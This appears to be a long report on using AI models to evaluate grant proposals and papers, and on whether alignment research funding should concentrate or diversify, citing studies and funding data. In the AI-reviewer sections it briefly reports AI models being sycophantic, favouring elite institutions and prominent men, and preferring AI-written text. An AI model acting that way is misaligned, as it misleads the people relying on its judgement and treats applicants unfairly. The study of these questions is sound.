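Some measures of agreement also favour middling scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested three models on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 for closeness to the human reviewers' average, where 1 is a perfect match, while a human reviewer left out of that average scored 0.835. Individual reviewers vary so much that a model could probably beat them by giving every paper the same middling score. Claude did more than this, because its scores also predicted acceptance better than chance, but its closer match to the human average is weak evidence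 that it judges papers better than human reviewers do.

### How well models agree with people and with each other

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with one another. It was given only two sections of each application. It was also small enough to run on the funder's secure computers, and a larger model might do better. Gemma's scores varied less than the reviewers', partly because the researchers averaged ten of its answers. In the largest call, the standard deviation on a six-point scale was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.83 for the reviewers.

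*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared a language model, Gemma, with experts on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma matched the experts best when it was given only the title and summary. The sample is small, but this suggests that the model relied more on cues such as the topic than on the details of the argument. Such a model could underrate a good idea on an unpromising subject.

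The Unjournal, which pays experts to publicly evaluate economics and policy research, compared GPT-5.2 Pro with its own evaluators on 55 papers. Its *Grant Proposal* describes the results as an early pilot. The model's ratings sometimes differed widely from the experts'. For example, the experts put a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, and GPT-5 Pro put it at the 87th.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied AI reviews of ICLR papers. The table gives the correlations between scores in each of the four studies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because some use individual reviewers' scores and others use averages.

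| Study | Material | Model with human | Human with human | Model with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | UK grant applications | 0.19 | 0.24 | – |
| Sandström and Thelwall | Swedish fellowship applications | 0.22 | about 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Machine-learning papers | 0.15 | – | 0.49 |
| The Unjournal | Economics and policy papers | 0.4–0.6 | – | – |

In the studies that compared models with each other, the models agreed more with one another than with people. If the models in the Swedish study agreed only because they had picked up the same merits as the experts, a model and an expert should correlate at about √(0.34 × 0.59) = 0.45. The actual correlation was half that, so the models share something that the experts don't. This could be real insight or a tendency to give high scores to certain topics and writing styles.

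Models also seem to have trouble picking out the best work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 300 ICLR papers. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none distinguished the papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters. Human scores did, but the comparison favours the humans because the conference had used their scores to make its decisions.

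AI reviews are not necessarily worse than human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer, and stronger models have come out since. But different AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human would.

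### One model for many funders

A more accurate evaluator can make things worse for researchers if every funder uses it. Suppose each of five funders has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual proposal. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 8%. If they all switch to one model that has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting it, each funder makes better decisions on average, but the chance that all five reject the proposal rises to 50%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still do worse overall than noisier, independent evaluators.

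Using models from different companies may not make evaluations much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because any sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may also agree because some questions are easy and others are hard. A fairer test would compare the models with people forecasting the same events.

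Human evaluators on a panel can also use the same AI model without telling the funder. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same ICLR paper raised the same problems. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. Overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, so either the detector missed some AI use or something else also contributed to the rise.

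Sealed scores don't solve this, because evaluators who never speak to each other may still have asked the same model. The effect on decisions could be small, though. Gusev cites a randomised trial at the 2026 ICML conference in which allowing limited AI use left scores and decisions almost unchanged. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of survey respondents under the trial's stricter policy admitted using AI anyway, so the trial didn't compare AI use with no AI use.

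### Novel work, polished prose and famous names

The most direct evidence on novelty comes from Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, as summarised by Liu and colleagues. Human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. The sample was small, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models gave more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than human experts did.

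AI may still be able to detect novelty when asked specifically to do so. In the University of Sussex's *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, LENS, a tool that analyses papers' full texts and references, came closest to matching experts' first judgements of the papers' novelty. A funder could ask for a separate novelty rating and decide how much weight to give it.

Some studies suggest that models prefer AI-written text. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared human and AI plans for eight research projects. The AI reviewers rated the AI plan higher for all eight projects, while a human panel preferred the human plan for five. The AI plans may have had real strengths. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs in which differences in quality explained a similar apparent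 preference.

Applicants can raise their scores by changing only the writing. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers without improving the science, the papers' AI review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, and the papers became more similar to one another. Someone with an unfamiliar idea might get a better score this way, but the rewrite could remove some of what made the idea distinctive.

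Liu and colleagues model what could happen if authors and reviewers both adapt. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful checking and quick signals of quality. In the model, AI-written papers that take little effort to produce increase reviewers' workload, which pushes reviewers toward quick signals and makes exploratory work less rewarding. With the researchers' illustrative numbers, a field can settle in either of two stable states. Reviewers accept the same number of papers in both, but the accepted work is worth 40% less in the state where they rely on quick signals. Because the numbers are invented, the model shows only that a field could get stuck in the worse state.

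There is also some evidence that AI models are biased toward prestige. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) provisionally summarises an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues changed the names and institutions on economics papers. The models favoured elite universities, and prominent men over prominent women. A funder can remove names before a model sees a proposal, but the idea may still identify the author.

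### Judging the research or judging where it came from

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about the related problem of how people could check alignment research done by AI. He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it, such as a researcher's motives and record or an AI model's training. Most real evaluation mixes the two.

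Research is easier to judge when it includes experiments or mathematical proofs that evaluators can check. Carlsmith says that people can only think and argue about conceptual research, such as a new theory of agency or an argument about systems nobody has built yet, and never get to see the answer. As with retroactive prizes, supporters of an unfamiliar conceptual agenda can therefore win over sceptics only by argument. AI evaluators have the same difficulty. Training them on expert opinion doesn't remove it, because experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and the developer has to decide which experts to copy.

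Process-focused evaluation can help a strange idea if the researcher proposing it has earned trust through other work. Someone who has often been right about things people could check deserves more of a hearing on claims that people can't check. A newcomer has no such record, so a funder that relied heavily on process would favour established researchers.

The same reasoning applies to choosing an AI evaluator. Carlsmith suggests studying how models behave where people can check their work, to learn how far to trust them where people can't. A fund could test a model on old proposals whose results are now known, including some that experts dismissed at the time. The results would need to have come out after the model's training data ended, or the model might have learned them. Even then, good judgement about experiments might not carry over to conceptual work.

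### What AI could do for unusual proposals

*Breaking the gatekeepers* argues that AI could counter reviewers' bias against unconventional research. The best argument for this is probably cost. The Unjournal spends about $1,700 to have two experts evaluate a paper. At that rate, evaluating the 581 applications in grantmaking.ai's first round would have cost almost $1 million, about as much as the round gave away. Running a model costs a few dollars per paper, so one could read every application in full, even strange ones that a busy person might reject after a quick look, for a few thousand dollars.

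A funder can also tell a model to argue for a minority view. The funder could run the model ten times, each time from a different view of the alignment problem, and show a human the strongest argument instead of the average score. How much the reviews vary seems to depend heavily on the system's design. On one measure of how much reviews differ, *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports 0.43 for human reviewers, 0.31 for a system of several specialised AI agents, and only 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained on past reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training on AI-written reviews reduces variety further. A model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so someone still has to judge whether the argument is good.

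A model has no career to protect, so the reputational reasons for herding don't apply to it. But models can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. A fund manager is therefore more likely to get an independent opinion if the instructions don't reveal their own.

Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks fairly safe. Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, about the same as another human did, and that roughly a quarter of the AI's points were ones no human had made. Replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers would reduce variety much more.

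### Funders that use AI

The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona already uses AI to screen biomedical proposals. According to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the foundation trained its system on past successful applications, which could easily count against proposals that don't resemble earlier winners. In one round, the system flagged 122 of 714 proposals as having little chance. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of these (38%), and the foundation rejected the other 76. Sandström and Thelwall explain that the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both reviewers agree with the AI. Sikimić (2025), in *Fair or Flawed?*, also recommends letting reviewers override AI suggestions.

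UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is still testing the use of AI in peer review. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that UKRI released data on up to 2,000 proposals so that this use could be studied, after applications had risen by more than 80% in seven years.

Coefficient Giving, which funds alignment research, has invited proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. The Unjournal wrote a proposal for that call, suggesting that Coefficient and similar organisations could use the project's results to learn when AI screening is reliable. The call shows that Coefficient is interested in AI reasoning, but Coefficient doesn't state there that it uses AI to choose grants.

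An alignment funder could also reverse la Caixa's procedure. People would make the first selection, and a model would then read the rejected proposals and pick a few for people to reconsider. If the model chose badly, the funder would waste a few hours of reading time, but no proposal would lose a grant because of it.

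## How much agreement a research field needs

Agreement among researchers is good once the evidence justifies it. If one way of aligning AI systems clearly worked, funders should put most of their money into it. Convergence is premature when a field concentrates on a few agendas before there is enough evidence to know which of them work. Much of that evidence appears only if somebody pursues an agenda, so if everyone abandons it, nobody finds out whether that was the right decision. A funder can ask whether a few more years of work on an unpopular agenda might still change researchers' minds, and whether that work would be worth more than what the people doing it could do instead.

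People can also agree about which agenda is most promising without all working on it. Philosophers of science have studied how a field should divide its researchers between rival approaches, mostly with simple mathematical models and simulations.

### Why some researchers should pursue the less likely approach

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. One morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49%. At noon an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist works on whichever theory is better supported, they all switch that afternoon, and nobody is left working on a theory that is almost as likely to be true. Kitcher argues that anyone directing the whole field would keep some chemists on each theory.

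The field's chance of success is the chance that the first approach works with the researchers it has, plus the same for the second, minus the chance that both work. Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of solving a problem if every researcher works on it, and 40% with half of them. Agenda B has a 30% chance with everyone and 20% with half. Putting everyone on A gives 50%. The result of splitting the researchers equally depends on how often the two agendas would succeed together:

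| Relation between the agendas | Chance that both work | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| B works only where A fails | 0% | 60% |
| They succeed independently | 8% | 52% |
| B works only where A also works | 20% | 40% |

Splitting is better if the chance that both work is below 10%. Kitcher sets this chance to zero to simplify the algebra and says similar conclusions follow when it isn't zero. In this example, though, the answer depends on that chance. Two agendas that rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work will tend to fail together, so funding both provides little protection against failure.

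Evaluators who score proposals one at a time can easily miss this. B is less likely to succeed than A at either level of staffing, so an accurate panel will always rank A higher. But once half the researchers are working on A, putting the other half on A adds 10 percentage points, while putting them on B adds 12 if the agendas are independent. An evaluator has to know what other people are funding to see B's advantage.

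### Rewards for being first

Ambition can lead researchers to work on different approaches even when they all agree that approach A is better than approach B. Kitcher supposes that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. Suppose there are 40 researchers, and A has a 50% chance of success and B a 30% chance as long as each has a reasonable number of people. If all 40 choose A, each has a 1.25% chance of the prize. Researchers improve their chances by moving to B until 25 are on A and 15 are on B, when everyone has a 2% chance.

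This fails if B needs a critical mass. If B has no chance of working with fewer than ten people, nobody gains by moving there alone, so all 40 stay on A. If ten people were enough to give B its full 30% chance, each of them would have a 3% chance of the prize. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. A funder that starts a new organisation around a neglected agenda does much the same thing.

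Michael Strevens used a similar argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this custom works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Alignment only partly meets that condition, because a second method can still be very useful. If two different methods of detecting dangerous behaviour each miss 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. Romero adds in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) that rewarding only the first discovery discourages people from repeating experiments. Alignment researchers need those repetitions because a company might rely on a published safety method that doesn't work.

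Kitcher's and Strevens's models also assume that researchers know how many people are working on each approach and how its chance of success depends on that number. The philosopher Michael Weisberg describes his and Ryan Muldoon's criticisms of these assumptions on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Small departures from the assumptions can change the results. Alignment researchers could perhaps count the people on each agenda, but they disagree widely about the chances of success.

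Even well-informed researchers can spread out across different agendas only if someone funds them. Researchers who want to be first have a reason to avoid a crowded agenda, but an evaluator who is rewarded for agreeing with her colleagues may fund it anyway, because they probably like it too. Her incentive is likely to matter more than the researchers' because she controls the money.

### When less communication helps

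Sharing results quickly can lead a whole field to give up on a good approach. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. At first they put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it, and both get mildly discouraging results by bad luck, which happens 16% of the time. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic puts the chance at only 46%. They all return to the old treatment, which provides no information about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and run another test.

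Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, everyone saw all the results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to settle on a treatment but chose the better one more often, because a run of unlucky results reached only a few people at a time.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of success rates and group sizes and found that the ring's advantage over the fully connected group mostly disappeared. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to under two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. The ring also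 helped larger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring found it 100% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Restricting communication to a ring therefore helps noticeably only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good. Alignment is a small field with noisy evidence, so it might meet some of these conditions. But choosing the worse of two almost equally good options does little damage. In Zollman's original simulation, the better treatment cures one extra patient in 1,000.

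Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest remedies that don't require anyone to ignore good data. Some researchers can keep testing an approach that looks worse, or the field can demand more evidence before dropping an approach. In alignment research, a funder could promise a small team several years of support so that one disappointing paper doesn't end the work.

A limited delay in sharing might still be useful. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which people who saw each other's solutions only every third round did best. They explored on their own in between and could still copy a good solution when someone found it. Sealed scoring followed by discussion, as suggested earlier, works in much the same way.

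The models support communication between researchers more than they support pressure to conform. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), simulated researchers share their evidence but are also biased toward acting like their neighbours. This bias generally makes them less likely to choose the better option. Conformity helps mainly when copying is the only way to learn what others know. Alignment evaluators can read each other's reasons, so they can learn from their colleagues without being rewarded for matching their verdicts.

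#### The ulcer example

Zollman's best-known historical example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In the usual account, a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the human stomach, and researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that bacteria are the main cause and later won a Nobel Prize.

For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language medical papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that hardly anyone was still working on bacteria. In one database search, only ten papers on ulcers also matched a term for bacteria, and most of those weren't about bacteria as a cause. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others had failed to reproduce their results. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced stomach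 acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't show harm from too much communication, and that other historical examples would be hard to find.

The case still shows that a field can abandon a correct idea for decades. It also suggests a different danger for alignment, because a treatment that relieved symptoms made finding the cause less urgent, and a safety method that works well on current models could do the same.

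### Searching an unknown landscape

In 2009, Weisberg and Muldoon built another kind of model, which represented research approaches as places on a map, with the most important discoveries on two hills. The simulated researchers could learn the height of a place only by going there. Some ignored everyone else's work, followers preferred places that others had already explored, and mavericks avoided those places.

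In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, groups of only followers did worse than groups whose members ignored each other, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive by giving them more discoveries to build on. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields, partly because being a maverick is likely to have greater drawbacks in real life than in the model.

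Later work weakened these conclusions. In 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind the original results and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. They also found reasons to doubt that copying others helps on more complicated landscapes. That year, Johanna Thoma argued that the mavericks' great success came from implausible assumptions about how researchers choose projects. In her model, groups did best when they mixed people who explored new areas with people who worked near existing discoveries, as long as researchers could move far enough from their current work and knew enough about what others were doing.

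So a funder shouldn't use the 2009 model to decide how many mavericks to support. Avin's simulations of funding lotteries, described earlier, also use a landscape and have similar limits. Thoma's condition seems relevant to alignment because researchers who have spent years on one method can't easily switch to another. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) points out that institutions also influence how a field divides its work. Funders therefore needn't wait for researchers to spread out by themselves.

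### The case for concentrating

The best argument for concentrating researchers on one agenda is that some research needs many people before it produces anything. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly at first, faster as the team grows, and then levels off. On this curve, an agenda with a fifth of the people it needs has only about a tenth of its full chance of success. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and five equally good agendas, each of which would have a 50% chance of success if all 100 worked on it. If 20 people work on each, every agenda has about a 5% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 26%, compared with 50% if everyone works on the same agenda.

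If an agenda needs only 30 people, the same field can fully staff three agendas and has much less reason to concentrate. Agendas differ a great deal in what they need. A theorist might make progress alone on a mathematical question, while a project that trains large models could need engineers and expensive computers before it gets any results. A fund that gives one small grant to each of 20 agendas may therefore be supporting the theoretical ones quite well and wasting its money on the rest.

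Researchers who share an agenda can also check each other's work. If only five people understand a method, an outside funder will find it hard to tell whether they are making progress. A larger group can reuse its tools and train newcomers, and its members are more likely to notice a mistake. This is a reason to want some agreement about methods and standards, even among people who disagree about which problem matters most.

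Exploring poor approaches has downsides too. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) gives the example of doctors who harm patients by continuing to test an inferior treatment. Some alignment projects could also do harm, as described earlier, so evaluators are useful when they reject them, even if the ideas are new. The paper also describes how tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking caused lung disease. AI companies could point to a divided field as a reason to delay expensive precautions.

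### The case for breadth

Researchers don't know which version of the alignment problem they will face. Suppose there is a 70% chance that powerful systems will have internals that people can learn to read, and agenda A works only in that case. However many people join A, its chance of success can't exceed 70%. An agenda that might work in the other 30% of cases can be worth funding even if it looks mediocre when judged alone.

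People who work closely together can also share mistakes without noticing. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) examines published claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several papers about the same claim, they tended to use the same methods and cite the same literature. Their papers agreed, but later experiments were less likely to confirm the claim. Ten papers from such a group are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. An evaluator who counts supportive papers will therefore tend to overrate a popular agenda whose researchers all use the same test.

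A shared mistake in alignment might also be harder to correct than the one about ulcers. Doctors could change their treatments once they learned about the bacteria. But if every major company relied on the same method to control its most capable systems, and that method stopped working above some level of capability, they might not get a chance to try another. A variety of approaches is most valuable against mistakes like this, which people can't easily discover beforehand.

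The best agenda may also change as AI systems do. In Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil's *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, people who all take the best current action are slower to learn that conditions have changed. If everyone in alignment works on what is most useful for today's models, there may be no research under way on what the next ones require. A small team that keeps working on another approach gives the field some research to build on.

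Wu and O'Connor think funders can provide this breadth by giving most of their money to the most promising theories and smaller amounts to others. They suggest more exploration where accuracy is very important, and less where a quick, decent answer would do. They also recommend long-term grants for labs that would find it expensive to change direction. For alignment, favoring the most promising theories in this way seems better than spreading money evenly, provided each smaller team has enough people to make progress. Wu and O'Connor add that researchers on less promising projects take a career risk for the good of the field, so funders may need to compensate them.

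### What less time changes

A shorter time horizon generally favours concentration, because people have less time to benefit from what they learn by exploring. Suppose a new approach has a 20% chance of being twice as productive as the current one, and otherwise achieves nothing. The whole field could find out by spending a year on it, but that year would produce on average only 0.4 times as much as a normal one. In each later year the field would use whichever approach was better, and would produce 1.2 times as much on average. The test raises expected total output only if the field has more than four years left, including the test year.

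If a tenth of the researchers could run the same test in a year, it would make up for the research time it used in about 1.3 years. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to avoid large experiments with unfamiliar agendas, but a much weaker reason to avoid small ones. Lack of time rules out a small experiment only if it couldn't produce anything useful soon enough.

Kitcher gives a formula for the related choice between two rival theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each theory is true, with the first more likely. Working only on the true theory is worth u₁, and working only on the false one costs the same amount. Splitting the researchers and settling the question is worth a smaller amount, u₂. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its present difficulties when researchers split, then splitting is better when

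p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the chances are 60% and 40%, u₁ is 100, u₂ is 60, and p is 50%, splitting is worth 30 and concentrating is worth 20. If less time reduces p to 30%, splitting is worth only 18, so concentrating is better. But the formula favors concentrating because it assumes that a field working only on the true theory is certain to succeed. Less time would reduce that field's chance of success too.

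Having less time can also strengthen the case for working on several agendas at once. With a long horizon, everyone could work on A first and turn to B if A failed. In the two-agenda example, this would give a 65% chance of success if the agendas are independent. With time for only one attempt, the chance is 50% if everyone works on A and 52% if the field splits between A and B. Researchers with little time should therefore drop agendas that can't succeed before the deadline, but may still want to pursue more than one of the rest.

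Nobody knows how much time the field has, and funders can plan for more than one possibility. Suppose it is equally likely to have two years or ten, and is considering the test that takes everyone a year. Running the test would set the field back by the equivalent of 0.4 years of normal work if it has two years, and put it ahead by 1.2 years if it has ten. On average the test is worth running, unless a year of work matters more than three times as much in the two-year case.

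## Whether funded alignment research has narrowed, and why

Alignment research has moved away from theory and toward experiments on existing AI models. But it hasn't clearly narrowed. Researchers now pursue dozens of agendas, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to an organisation that relies heavily on theory. Formal rewards for agreement can explain little of the shift, since they apply to only a small part of the funding. Hiring by AI companies and the ease of experimenting on current models probably explain more.

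### What alignment researchers work on

A history of AI safety compiled in 2026 lists 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations. The compiler sorted them into families of research. The foundations and strategy family covers philosophical work on global risks, forecasting, research on how an AI could learn human values, and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents). Its share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety rose to about 60%.

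Those percentages exaggerate the decline. The first period has only nine events, so 67% is six of them. The last has 82, excluding grants, so 6% is about five. This family had nearly as many events in the latest two and a half years as in the first nine years, and its share fell because everything else grew. Some of that growth appears only because the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly.

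Two of the older institutions stopped this kind of work in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations, switched from technical research to communications and policy.

An agenda can also leave the field because it succeeded. Training a model on people's preferences between its answers began as safety research, and companies now use it to build ordinary chatbots. A keyword search finds 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, but few people still call it a safety agenda. In similar searches over the same years, safety papers rose from 351 to 3,813 and interpretability papers from 69 to 657, so interpretability fell from about 20% of the total to 17%. The searches don't match exactly, but they give no sign that interpretability has crowded out other research.

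Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a more detailed picture of the year to November 2025. The reviewers grouped papers and posts into agendas if they shared methods, aims or a circle of researchers. Adding up the entries in the review's data table gives these totals:

| Kind of research | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share of papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying and shaping models' behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% |
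| Studying models' internals | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs or many people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Some papers count more than once because the reviewers could list them under several agendas. The theory row leaves out theoretical work on other subjects, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.

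These agendas rest on different guesses about how hard alignment will be. Of the 62 agendas the reviewers rated, they judged 25 to be meant for an average case, 19 for a pessimistic case and 18 for the worst case. This spread is useful because agendas that depend on the same assumption tend to fail together, as in the example based on Kitcher's model.

Staff numbers are much more lopsided. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through repeated rounds of training. The two agendas with that name account for only 18 papers and posts. Theory accounts for 65, but the reviewers' estimates for eight of its nine agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. Most of the 500 work for AI companies, so the size of that group reflects what companies need more than what grant evaluators like.

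Headcount estimates are especially rough for small agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave a range of 1 to 10 people for one agenda, and a researcher replied that the right number was 2. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also relies on guesses about what fraction of some organisations' staff worked on AI safety.

Comparing the review's yearly editions doesn't show whether the field has narrowed. According to its *Methodology* page, the 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, while the field is growing by around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would have raised 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase came from searching harder. The reviewers also changed their main categories. They admit that they mostly capture work already easy to write a paper about, so they probably undercount the strangest research every year.

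### What Coefficient Giving has funded

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, seems to have concentrated its 2024 technical grants on evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. An outside analyst sorted the grants in its public database, mostly by title, and found that 68% of the $28 million went to this work. Grants for all other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

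The true share may have been much lower, because the analyst was writing two months before the end of the year and the funder had not yet published every grant. The funder says it spent about $50 million on technical safety in 2024. If all of the missing $22 million went to other research, the share for evaluations would be 38%. One of the funder's grantmakers replied that many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. The grantmaker also disputed the analyst's worry that evaluations wouldn't lead to action, arguing that evidence of what models can do might persuade people to pay for safeguards.

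The largest grants looked quite different by 2026. Manifund counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million in 2026 up to the start of November. Those totals cover policy and training as well as research, and exclude three large technical grants that Coefficient has announced but not added to its database: $160 million for Resolution, and the grants to Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute described earlier. Together, these three are worth about as much as the 75 grants counted for 2026. Coefficient's technical money is therefore going to a wider range of approaches than in 2024, but three decisions account for a large part of it.

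Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is the best single piece of evidence against narrowing. It is more than three times what the funder says it spent on all technical safety research in 2024. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

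Resolution plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, any of which might fail, and to automate much of the work. In its launch post, Resolution argues that companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence in advance that a superintelligent system will be safe. It also argues that theory makes automation more useful, because AI systems can generate far more research than people can check, and a proof is a much better filter than another experimental result. The founders think AI systems have only recently become good enough at theory for this to work.

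The grant makes theory much less neglected but does less to spread decisions about which theories to pursue across more groups. Resolution's researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, so two groups that used to choose their own projects now belong to one organisation. Coefficient is its only funder for now. An agenda that doesn't produce proofs or other checkable results may gain little from the emphasis on automation. Resolution does have a small budget for grants to outside researchers, which could help some of them.

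If reliance on one donor shapes the field, the mix of research should change sharply whenever that donor makes a big decision. This has happened several times. In 2017, a single $30 million grant to OpenAI made up about 70% of Open Philanthropy's recorded spending on technical safety. In 2024, one call for proposals shifted its money toward evaluations, and in 2026 the Resolution grant shifted it toward theory. These shifts make funding for any one agenda unstable, but they aren't a steady trend toward fewer agendas.

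### Whether more funders mean more variety

Governments and companies now fund some research that looks quite unlike the mainstream. ARIA, a British government research agency, has budgeted about $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to develop AI whose outputs come with a mathematical guarantee that they meet a safety specification. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of other funders, announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million.

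OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of that, partly out of concern about narrowness. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that current methods might not scale as expected, and that outside researchers should therefore do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". The project's subjects include computational complexity and game theory. A company unsure of its own methods has good reason to pay outsiders to try different ones, since their work will be most valuable if the company's methods fail.

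But a new funder may choose the same kind of work as existing ones. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round in which the fund picked 11 projects from over 100 proposals. The projects cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and several are evaluations, so the fund is adding money to a subject that was already popular.

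Several funders can also choose the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters for 2025, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and presents their support as a vote of confidence in FAR.AI's research agenda. Their support would be stronger evidence for the agenda if the five had decided independently. A list of backers can't show whether they did, because five funders might back the same organisation through herding or because each carefully judged it to be good on its merits.

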